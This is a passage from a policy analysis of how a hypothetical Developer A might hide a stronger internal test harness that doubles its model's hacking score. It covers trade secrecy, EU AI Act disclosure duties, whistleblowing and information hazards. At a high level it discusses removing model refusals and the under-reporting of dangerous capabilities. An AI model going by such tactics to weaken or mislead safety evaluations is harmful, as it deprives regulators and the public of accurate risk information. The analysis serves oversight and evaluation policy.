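*Borel* would be a useful precedent for judging A's conduct because, like the English rule in *Stokes*, it would stop A from relying on the score of 22. Its duty to test would also apply to competitors that had never looked for a better method, so they would gain less from ignorance. *Beshada* is harder to apply because, although a court can make a company compensate people for a danger that nobody could have discovered, the AI Office cannot require a test that nobody has invented. *Feldman* would fit better. A company that claimed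 no stronger test was available would have to prove it, and A could not honestly do so.

The asbestos lawsuits also depended on people who had fallen ill and knew which products they had worked with. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used A's model, let alone that A had a test that revealed the danger. The AI Office can demand documents from A before anyone is hurt, but it has to know what to ask for, and A may reply that its harness details are trade secrets.

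## Trade secrecy and what regulators can see in confidence

Developer A may well be right that its harness is a trade secret, but that would not entitle it to withhold the harness from the AI Office. Trade secret law mainly protects a company against people who take or leak its information, such as a hacker or a departing engineer. Other laws determine what the company must tell regulators and the public, and they let A withhold far more from the public than from the AI Office.

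### What qualifies as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The main US federal statute similarly requires reasonable secrecy measures, and the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and could not easily obtain it by proper means.

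Much of what an AI company knows can meet these conditions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an article for the legal website Lawfare, mentions system prompts, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

A's harness easily qualifies as a trade secret if it also improves the product, because a competitor that learned how it worked could sell a better security product. A would also have to protect it, for instance by limiting access and having its engineers sign confidentiality agreements. The harness could qualify even if every component were public, because the directive also covers the way components fit together. But if any expert could easily work out the same combination, it is probably not a trade secret. It might then also be accessible knowledge, which A would have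 to use under one reading of the state of the art.

The claim to trade secrecy is weaker for a method that is useful only for testing, such as a recipe for training a model further on weapons material. A competitor that learned the recipe could still save months of experiments, which may be enough to give the recipe commercial value.

Secrecy would also save A the cost of stronger safeguards for as long as regulators did not know the method. This saving probably does not count towards trade secret protection. The US definition depends on what other people could gain from the information, and a rival gains little by discovering that its own model is dangerous too. A recital of the EU directive refers to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, which hardly describes an interest in passing a weaker test. But A needs only one legitimate source of value, so a method that would save a rival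 €1 million in research could be a trade secret even if A hid it mainly to save €60 million in safeguards.

### Redactions under American state laws

Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan as they stood in September 2025. Each would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, including details of how they test for catastrophic risks, while letting them redact trade secrets.

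He describes two ways this could hide important information. A redaction may be justified and still leave the public unable to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer might invent an efficient testing procedure that competitors could copy once they knew its basic premise, and so redact the whole procedure. A company may also redact something that is only arguably a trade secret, because it has other reasons to hide it and nobody is likely to challenge the claim.

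Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception to deal with justified redactions. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold anything the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them, though it could still redact for public safety or national security. For doubtful claims, he proposes that developers send their redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general. After hearing from the developer, the attorney general could challenge a redaction, and the developer would then publish a corrected version.

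For A, Hattingh's public-interest exception would probably require publication of the score but not the harness. People need to know that the model can solve 46 tasks to understand its risk, but they don't need the code. Other developers would then learn that a much stronger method exists, which would give them a reason to look for it and make a small safety margin harder to defend. Their own tests would still produce the weaker result until they found the method, so the exception would reduce the harm from narrowing but not end it.

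California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after the article appeared. The enacted law lets a developer make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no public-interest exception and no special procedure for challenging redactions.

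SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This prohibition is a more serious obstacle for A than the redaction rules. A could describe the harness as a trade secret and redact the details, but citing the 22 as evidence that the model was well below the high-risk tier would be a considerable risk.

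New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the Californian law closely, and developers there may also redact trade secrets. The New York bill that Hattingh read would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted protocol. He points out that it neither required them to ask nor specified what they could do with the document.

Illinois went further than California by including audits in its law, SB 315. Hattingh considered audits the most promising safeguard in the Illinois and Michigan bills of 2025. Under those bills, an outside auditor would have checked at least once a year whether the developer followed its own protocol and, to a lesser extent, whether the protocol met the legal requirements, including those on redaction. But he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle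 disputed trade secret claims.

A more basic limit is that an audit against a developer's own protocol can enforce only what the protocol requires, so the developer has a reason to promise little. If A commits to testing with the best published method, it can comply by reporting 22. If it commits to using the strongest method available to it, an auditor who finds the harness can report a breach.

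### Confidentiality claims about chemicals

The history of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, suggests that companies label too much information confidential when officials rarely check. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information they claimed was confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency lacked the resources to examine most of these claims. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

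These figures do not show that most of the claims were unjustified. A notice counted towards the 95% even if the company wanted to protect only one item in it. The agency also chose claims it already suspected, and some companies may have given in because a dispute would have cost more than the secret was worth. Still, a company that overclaimed ran very little risk, and the same is true of an AI developer in a state where nobody has to review its redactions.

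Congress tightened the chemicals law in 2016. Companies must now justify most secrecy claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The agency must review nearly all claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. This is close to Hattingh's second proposal. He also notes that under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, the public can petition for a challenge to a claim.

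The chemicals law also separates safety results from manufacturing methods. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies confidential, but they can protect details in them that would reveal how they make the chemical. If AI laws made the same distinction, A would have to publish the 46 and could protect the harness. Hattingh's public-interest exception would probably have the same result, but a clear rule about test results would be harder for A to dispute. A method useful only for testing would be harder to classify, because it is part of the safety study, not of making the product.

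### Whether states could require more disclosure later

Hattingh also worries that generous redaction clauses could make later, stricter laws unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. Whether forced disclosure counts as a taking depends largely on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy.

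The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and a 1978 amendment to the pesticide law allowed the agency to disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Disclosing later data was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the new terms when it applied. Disclosing data from before 1972 was not a taking either, because the government had made no promise of confidentiality at that time. The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, so Hattingh is mistaken in writing that it struck down part of the law.

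A federal appeals court extended the protection in 2002. Massachusetts had passed a law allowing it to publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce public health risks. The state had never promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that AI developers could use a similar argument if states let them redact trade secrets for several years and then changed the rules.

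The danger is probably smaller for evaluation methods than for tobacco recipes, because a cigarette maker may use the same recipe for decades, while a harness built for this year's model may be obsolete in two years. A state could therefore announce a stricter rule, apply it only to methods developed afterwards, and lose little by leaving the old ones secret. *Monsanto* supports this approach, because the company could not object to terms it knew in advance. Hattingh also mentions the option of making disclosure a condition of a benefit such as protection from liability.

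### What signatories must tell the AI Office

The EU AI Act protects trade secrets mainly by restricting what officials may do with them. Under Article 55(3), any information that authorities obtain under the article, "including trade secrets", is protected by Article 78, which requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. This duty would have little purpose if providers could refuse to hand them over.

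The Code is more specific about what signatories must hand over. Besides the evaluation results and the account of elicitation, Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place and its risks when fully elicited. The Code also asks for at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. If A reported the run that gave 46, officials could read parts of it and see how the harness was used. Measure 7.7 rules out redactions for commercial reasons.

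Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to prepare certain documents and give them to the office on request. These include a detailed description of its evaluations, including their results and strategies, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for relying on a particular method.

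The public receives much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary and need only describe the results at a high level. The table applies these measures to A, assuming A has run the harness on its new model.

| Information | Public summary | Model Report | On request |
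|---|---|---|---|
| The score of 22 | General description | Yes, with the method | Detailed description |
| The score of 46 | A may try to remove it as commercially sensitive | Yes, because it is relevant to the risk | Detailed description |
| How the harness works | A can remove it | As far as needed to explain how A elicited the model | Detailed description |
| Why A relied on the 22 | Not expressly required | Part of A's case that the risk is acceptable | A's reasons for its choice of method |

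A could try to avoid all this by never running the harness on the new model. Suppose its engineers built the harness for the previous model, saw the score double, and put it aside. A would have no score of 46 to report, though it would have every reason to expect a similar result. A might have to document the choice not to run the harness as a "key decision", but an official would see that document only if A agreed that the decision was key and the official asked for it.

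### The first requests for information

The AI Office can formally request information rather than rely on what companies volunteer. In March 2026, before the office had enforcement powers, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, the regulatory news service MLex reported (Bertuzzi, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests that August.

Sources differ on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while a law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, which is consistent with either date. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers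 and may well have seen the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the rules by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, written on the weekend of 29 August.

MLex reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies. In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions, and a second group of about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market.

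TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman called its requests to more than 30 AI companies "simple". But a company that ignores a request under Article 91, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined, according to Mondaq.

A's answer would depend heavily on how the office worded its question. If the office asked which tests supported the decision to release the model, A could answer with the 22 and accurately describe the published method. If it asked for the highest score anyone at A had obtained on the same tasks by any method, 22 would be a false answer. The office could ask this without knowing that the harness exists. It could also ask whether A knew of a method likely to give a higher score, which would cover a harness that A had put aside.

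The office can also test models itself under Article 92. A complete Model Report would not prevent it from testing A's models, because the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks at EU level, even when the provider's information is sufficient. The Commission is building secure environments for these tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

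But officials who test A's model with the best published method will get 22, just as A did. They would find the 46 only if they could elicit the model as well as A's engineers can, or if they obtained the harness. The office has limited resources for this. Of its 140 staff, 40 were working on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Asking A what it knows would take much less work than trying to rediscover it.

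### Evaluators inside the company

The Code already requires independent external evaluations of most new models, but the evaluators may see only part of what the company knows. They should receive past evaluation results "as appropriate", which leaves the company some room to decide what they need. Evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information must also agree to protect it.

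In July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal to score external evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the provider. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the proposal. Virkkunen said the office had sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations along with the August requests.

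An embedded evaluator would be more likely to find A's harness. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for an online workshop in January 2027, describes embedded evaluators as qualified outsiders with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An evaluator with that access could read the engineers' messages or ask them for their best result. The evaluator would only need to recognise that A had a better harness than the published one, without knowing how to build one.

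Whether anyone else would hear about it is unsettled. The workshop's questions include what embedded evaluators should be free to publish, when a provider may redact or delay their reports, and whether a report should indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Such a notice would help counter narrowing, because an evaluator could write that A has a confidential method with materially higher results than those in its public summary. Readers would then know not to treat the 22 as an upper bound, and the harness would remain secret.

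An evaluator embedded with A's staff for a year may come to share their view of what counts as a realistic test, which is presumably why the Commission's list of possible topics includes rotating evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods. A could also keep the harness in a part of the company that the agreement does not cover. The workshop is due to discuss how to resolve disputes about scope.

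### Reports from employees

A's engineers already know about the harness and the 46. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which the engineers could use to report both. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, but these companies would rarely know about a method used only inside A.

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an engineer can lawfully report A even if the report contains trade secrets, provided it meets the directive's conditions. The Code adds some protection by listing, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a signatory does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

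Many of these engineers work in the United States, though. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Federal trade secret law also gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore be safer telling California's attorney general about the harness than telling the AI Office, although the EU has the stricter rules on elicitation.

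Even a well-protected engineer may not see anything to report. The law on private methods is unclear, A may have given its staff a plausible reason for relying on the published test, and an unused harness does not look like wrongdoing. An engineer is more likely to come forward if A has told the office something the engineer knows to be false, so precise questions from the office would also make whistleblowing more useful.

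### Applying a confidential method to other developers

If A does tell the office about its harness in confidence, the office still cannot send the code to other developers without A's consent, because that would breach Article 78. Those developers' models may be just as underestimated, but the office could not fairly punish them for failing to use a method they had no way of learning about. A method known only to A and the office therefore cannot bind other companies as part of the state of the art.

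The office could still pass on the general lesson by warning all signatories that published cyber tests can miss more than half of the tasks a model can solve. It would not need to name A or explain the technique. Measure 2.1 (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to consider relevant information from the office when they identify systemic risks, and they must also use it when they estimate those risks.

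If the harness helped every model in the same proportion as A's, a rival that scored 20 with the published method would score about 42 with the harness, which would put it in the tier that starts at 40. After the warning, that rival would struggle to justify a safety margin of ten. But better elicitation helps some models much more than others, so a general warning would impose stronger safeguards on some companies that do not need them. Those companies could object that the office was relying on evidence they could not examine. The office would have a better answer if independent experts had checked the harness in confidence and tried it on several models.

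It might also run the harness on rivals' models itself. A would probably object that it had supplied the harness only to assess its own model. Also, if the office sent the harness's prompts to a model on a rival's servers, the rival could read its own logs and learn how the harness works. Running the model in the Commission's own test environment would avoid this, but the rival would then have to let a copy of the model, its most valuable asset, leave its control.

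American pesticide law offers a way to share the benefit of confidential data. Under the 1978 rules at issue in *Monsanto*, the agency could use one company's safety data when considering a competitor's application, in many cases only if the competitor offered to pay for the data. The competitor was willing to pay because the data helped it sell its product. But A's harness would usually make a rival's model harder to sell, by showing that the model needs more safeguards. No rival would volunteer to pay for that, so any payment to A would have to come from public funds or a compulsory fee.

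A warning to all signatories would nevertheless make A more willing to talk to the office. In the earlier calculation, telling the office in confidence cost A €60 million over 12 months. If a warning made competitors add safeguards too, and this won A €2 million a month in business, the cost would fall to €36 million, still more than the €24 million A expects to lose by staying silent. But if precise questions, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers doubled the chance of discovery to 2% a month, silence would cost €48 million, and A would do better to tell the office.

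## Information hazards as a reason not to publish

Developer A could tell the AI Office everything and still refuse to publish its harness, arguing that criminals would use it to break into computers. Unlike trade secrecy, this reason concerns harm to other people, and it can be a good one. It is also convenient for a company that wants to narrow the published state of the art, because outsiders can hardly judge how dangerous a method is without seeing it.

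### What makes an elicitation method hazardous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a capable reader may work out the details. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which someone makes public information more dangerous by pointing to it.

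A's harness code would be hazardous data, and a sentence explaining its main trick might be a hazardous idea. Even the score of 46 carries some risk because, as Bostrom notes, showing that something is possible can help others achieve it. That risk is probably small here, since the UK AI Security Institute and others have already published large gains from better elicitation, so attackers know it is worth trying.

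Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include the risk to a firm that a competitor will obtain its intellectual property. By the same logic, publishing the 46 would be an information hazard for A, because A would then have to pay for stronger safeguards. A company that cites an information hazard as its reason for secrecy should therefore say who would be harmed.

Publishing elicitation methods could harm the public. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model has to do much of the attacker's work, such as getting past the model's refusals, giving it tools and letting it try again after a failure. Anyone with the same method and access to the model can repeat that work for a real attack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest,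 but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share". In practice, testing is hard to separate from elicitation, because a test with poor elicitation reveals little about what the model can do.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 language models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI research.

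Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 criminal groups would like to use A's harness, and ten of them could build one like it without help. A general description might be enough for another ten, a detailed paper for 40 and working code for 75. These numbers are invented, but they show why the amount of detail published can matter more than whether anything is published at all.

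Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether defenders already know of the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it would be to spread. These factors favor publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers can install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

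Elicitation methods fall between these two cases, depending mainly on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

| Factor | Software flaw | Elicitation method for a hosted model | Elicitation method for a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often | Often for prompts, rarely for expensive fine-tuning | More easily, since nobody can watch them experiment |
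| Could they apply it? | Easily, if someone shares working code | Only while they have access to the model | Yes, if they can afford the computing |
| Is there an effective fix? | Usually a patch | Stronger safeguards or restricted access | None for copies that people already have |
| How easily does the fix spread? | Often by automatic update | The developer changes its own servers | Each possible target has to protect itself |

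Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising one another by voice. This concern is weaker for a method that works only on hosted models, because a few developers can respond centrally. The concern is at least as serious if the method also works on downloadable models.

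The framework leaves out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe do mention that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account, which is the benefit most at risk from narrowing.

### The full case for withholding

A's harness probably works on other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download. Publishing it would give every attacker with a suitable model a better tool. A can still publish later if it waits, but it cannot take back a published paper. Leaving out the code may not help for long because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a paper without practical tools often leads others to build them.

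In biology the possible harm is larger and the defences are worse, because some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. If publishing a method added even a 0.01% chance of an attack that cost €1 trillion, the expected harm would be €100 million, five times what publication was worth to A in the earlier calculation. A responsible company would keep the method private even if it lost a good deal of credit.

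But secrecy can also cause the same harm. A rival that tests its model with the weaker method may release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards. If this added a 0.02% chance of the same attack, publishing would be safer. Nobody has measured either probability, and a company with a commercial interest in the answer is badly placed to estimate them alone.

Sharing the method in confidence would reduce both risks. The Code's drafters expected Article 55 to bind only a few companies, so A could reach most of the developers who need the harness without publishing it. Academic researchers, however, would lose the chance to criticise and improve it. The offer would also be good evidence of A's sincerity, because A could not keep the standard low while teaching its rivals and the AI Office to use the better test.

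Shevlane and Dafoe reject arguments for publishing such as a developer's claim that a university will soon publish something similar, because every researcher could make them. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. The same reasoning also counts against routine secrecy, since if every developer withheld its best elicitation methods, the published state of the art would depend entirely on outsiders.

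### What an information hazard can justify

Information hazards give A no reason to leave the 46 out of its Model Report. If attackers already have a harness like A's, publishing it adds little hazard, and the Code requires A to match their methods in its tests. If they do not have one, publishing it may be hazardous, but that is a reason only against publication. Attackers learn nothing when A runs the harness on its own servers, and they should not learn anything from a report that officials must keep confidential.

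A could reply that the 22 is accurate as long as the harness stays secret, since attackers don't have it today. But the model's safety would then depend on that secrecy, which had only a 21% chance of lasting six months in the earlier example with five outside groups.

A foreign intelligence service may have an equivalent harness even if ordinary criminals do not. If A's risk scenarios include the intelligence service, A has to test at that service's level, but A may still be right to keep the harness from the criminals. A can therefore have both a sound reason not to publish the harness and a duty to report 46.

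Using a method can itself be hazardous. A model that testers have fine-tuned on weapons material is dangerous, and someone might steal it. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, addresses this by requiring appropriate security measures when evaluation teams get heightened access to a model. In the extreme case where the training material would itself be a recipe for a weapon, a developer might reasonably decide not to use the strongest method. It should then tell the office and use a larger safety margin.

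A more dangerous result does not strengthen the case for withholding it from officials. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials need to know immediately. They can use the result to prepare defences without knowing the method that produced it.

The rules for public disclosure are looser. Signatories can remove material from their published summaries if publishing it would undermine their safety or security measures. A technique for defeating a model's refusals clearly fits this exception. A's harness fits it less well if it only makes the model better at hacking, although A could still claim that the details are commercially sensitive.

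### Four tests for a hazard claim

An outsider who cannot see a method can still ask four questions about a company's claim that it is too dangerous to publish:

- What would publication add to what people can already read?
- Would a less detailed description give other testers most of the benefit?
- Has the company shown the method in confidence to someone independent?
- When does the claim expire, or at least come up for review?

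Asking what publication would add to public knowledge prevents a company from calling a well-known technique hazardous. Shevlane and Dafoe would object that a paper's small contribution should not excuse it, because a series of harmless-looking papers can add up to a dangerous technology. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, for instance, critics said that its text was too hard to control for use in disinformation, but later research began to solve that problem. The assessment should therefore cover the line of research as well as the paper. If a company's claim covers a whole line of research, the company should say so, so that outsiders can check how much of it is already public.

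In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content, which includes its questions, answers and scoring rules, from its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They would keep the content private and publish the design, much as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Their main aim is to stop developers from training models on the questions, but the same division can reduce hazards. For a harness, A could publish the type of technique, its cost and the size of the improvement.

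This does not work when the idea itself is the hazard and one sentence would be enough for a skilled attacker. Conspicuous secrecy is also risky. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

Confidential sharing is the hardest test for a company that is deliberately narrowing the published state of the art. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under the standard, a report should describe its elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer should give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that details were withheld and that an independent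 party has seen them. However, the standard is voluntary, and the developer decides what is sensitive.

Setting a fixed date to publish a hazardous method would be risky, because the hazard can grow as well as shrink. It shrinks if someone else publishes an equivalent method or if the only model on which the method works goes out of use, but it grows if people can download stronger models and apply the method to them. Instead of fixing a date, a company could name the events that would end its claim that the method is hazardous, and review that claim at set times, such as whenever it updates the Model Report.

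### OpenAI's study of worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published a study in which it had trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In a short paragraph on responsible disclosure, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the paper might teach adversaries to do the same, but judge that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk because they share only high-level details. They did not release the weights of the fine-tuned models.

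Wallace and colleagues disclosed many of their results, including what failed. On the hacking tasks, no additional technique improved the score by more than four percentage points. The model fine-tuned to use a web browser made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges.

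The paper probably gave attackers little information that wasn't already public. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. Researchers had already published many ways to remove refusals, and people had posted "uncensored" versions of other models. Reports of failed techniques might save an attacker some time, but they also help other developers decide what to test.

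The less detailed description was still enough for a developer with its own training system to run a similar study, as Wallace and colleagues hoped others would. But the developer could not reproduce OpenAI's exact results, because it would lack some of the training data and the details of the procedure. The missing detail also limits how far the paper can raise the legal standard. If the published state of the art is simply "fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks", a developer that does so half-heartedly can claim to have met it.

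The evidence of confidential sharing is less clear. OpenAI ran some of the biology tests with SecureBio, and the paper thanks SecureBio and METR for feedback. Readers cannot tell from this which training details either organisation saw. The kind of statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend would have included that information.

The disclosure paragraph sets no date for reconsidering what OpenAI withheld, and the risks of releasing the withheld items may change in different ways over time. As stronger downloadable models appear, the fine-tuned weights become less dangerous relative to what attackers can get elsewhere, but the training procedure could become more dangerous because attackers could apply it to those models. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" threshold.

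As far as the paper shows, OpenAI's concern about hazards affected only what it published, which is the most important point in the company's favour. It still tested with its best internal techniques, though it admits that more elaborate harnesses might have raised the scores.

### A biology study with private questions

The 2026 study of biology novices by Zhang and colleagues poses a different hazard, an attention hazard. It reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards, and this finding could attract people with bad intentions. The participants used ordinary AI tools, so the paper reveals no powerful elicitation method. The finding also shows that developers' safeguards need work, and it would be hard to warn them without reporting it.

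Zhang and colleagues describe the volunteers, time limits, available models and types of task, but do not publish most of the test material. The answers were public for only two of the eight sets of tasks. A few participants found some of those questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of the two sets early. Keeping questions private therefore protects the test as well as the public, and this reason for secrecy lasts for as long as testers use the questions.

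Four of the test sets in the study also appear in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where SecureBio supplied them as external evaluations. Although the questions were unpublished, a specialist organisation could still use them to test more than one company's models and report comparable scores.

A could similarly give its harness to a trusted evaluator, which would run it on rivals' models and publish only the scores. Rivals would have less chance to study the harness in their own logs, because the Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without permission. The danger from criminals would explain a refusal under those terms only if A had reason to doubt the evaluator's security.

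## Describing the state of the art narrowly

Keeping the harness secret works for Developer A only until someone else publishes one like it. Suppose a university team posts a preprint, a paper that has not yet passed peer review, with the code for a similar harness. A's new model solves 44 tasks with that harness. A can still report 22 if it describes the state of the art narrowly enough to exclude the preprint.

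It could count only standardised or peer-reviewed methods, assume unskilled attackers or limited use of the model, compare the model only with an older one, or treat common industry practice as the most anyone can demand. None of these requires keeping anything secret, and each is legitimate in some contexts. The Code excludes some of them more clearly than others.

### Counting only standardised or peer-reviewed methods

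A's best argument is that Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), requires "standardised" protocols and tools. A could say that a preprint is not standardised and that unreviewed papers often contain mistakes. If peer review took eight months, A could use this argument for two-thirds of the year in which it expects to sell the model, and an official standard could take years.

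But a standardised protocol also has to reflect the state of the art, so an outdated official standard fails this requirement. "Standardised" may mean only that testers follow the same documented procedure each time, which A could do with the preprint's code.

The Code supports A even less. Samwald and colleagues accept peer review there as one way to show that a result is reproducible, but also accept reproduction by an independent third party, or the secure release of data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office. A could check the preprint itself by running the code, and if its model then breaks into 44 practice servers, the successes are real whether or not a journal has accepted the paper.

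An earlier version might have helped A slightly more. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for results reported to the office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading journal. This set a standard for quality without requiring anyone to publish, and the drafters left it out of the final text.

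### Weak attackers and limited uses

A could accept the preprint and still argue that the criminals in its risk scenarios could not use it. The third draft required elicitation "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk and noted that some potential attackers might be unable to elicit a model fully. The final text also ties the minimum level of elicitation to the attackers in a company's own scenarios.

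However, one skilled person can build a harness that thousands of unskilled people can use. Once the preprint's code is online, an amateur only has to download it. A scenario with amateurs should therefore include the tools they can obtain as well as those they can build.

Companies' risk tiers can encourage the opposite mistake, which is to elicit a model only as well as a novice would. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, defines the second of its three tiers for chemical and biological risk by the help a model gives novices. But the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone, so this definition doesn't justify limiting testers to a novice's skill.

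A developer can do something similar by assuming a limited use of its model. For example, A could test the model as a chat assistant with a small token budget, although some customers will run it for days inside their own software. The third draft told signatories to consider "reasonably foreseeable integrations" of the model into other systems. The final rule depends more on what the company itself plans or knows, so a developer that avoided learning what its customers build would have fewer uses to match in its tests.

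Other parts of the Code make such ignorance harder to defend. Signatories must monitor their models after release, and under a recital they should consider reasonably foreseeable software and computing resources. They must also explain their assumptions about use in the Model Report, so an official could at least ask A why it expected nobody to build an agent.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

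Appendix 2 of the Code lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. Three conditions apply:

- The company does not foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant, quick benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The company may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
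- The company knows of no difference between the models that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that it is greater.

A would still have to run its own evaluations. But it could release the model without independent external evaluations of that risk, and would not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the comparison held for every identified risk, A could also skip the regular six-monthly update of its Model Report and not publish a summary of the report. The exemption mostly removes evaluation by outsiders, who are the most likely to try the preprint's harness.

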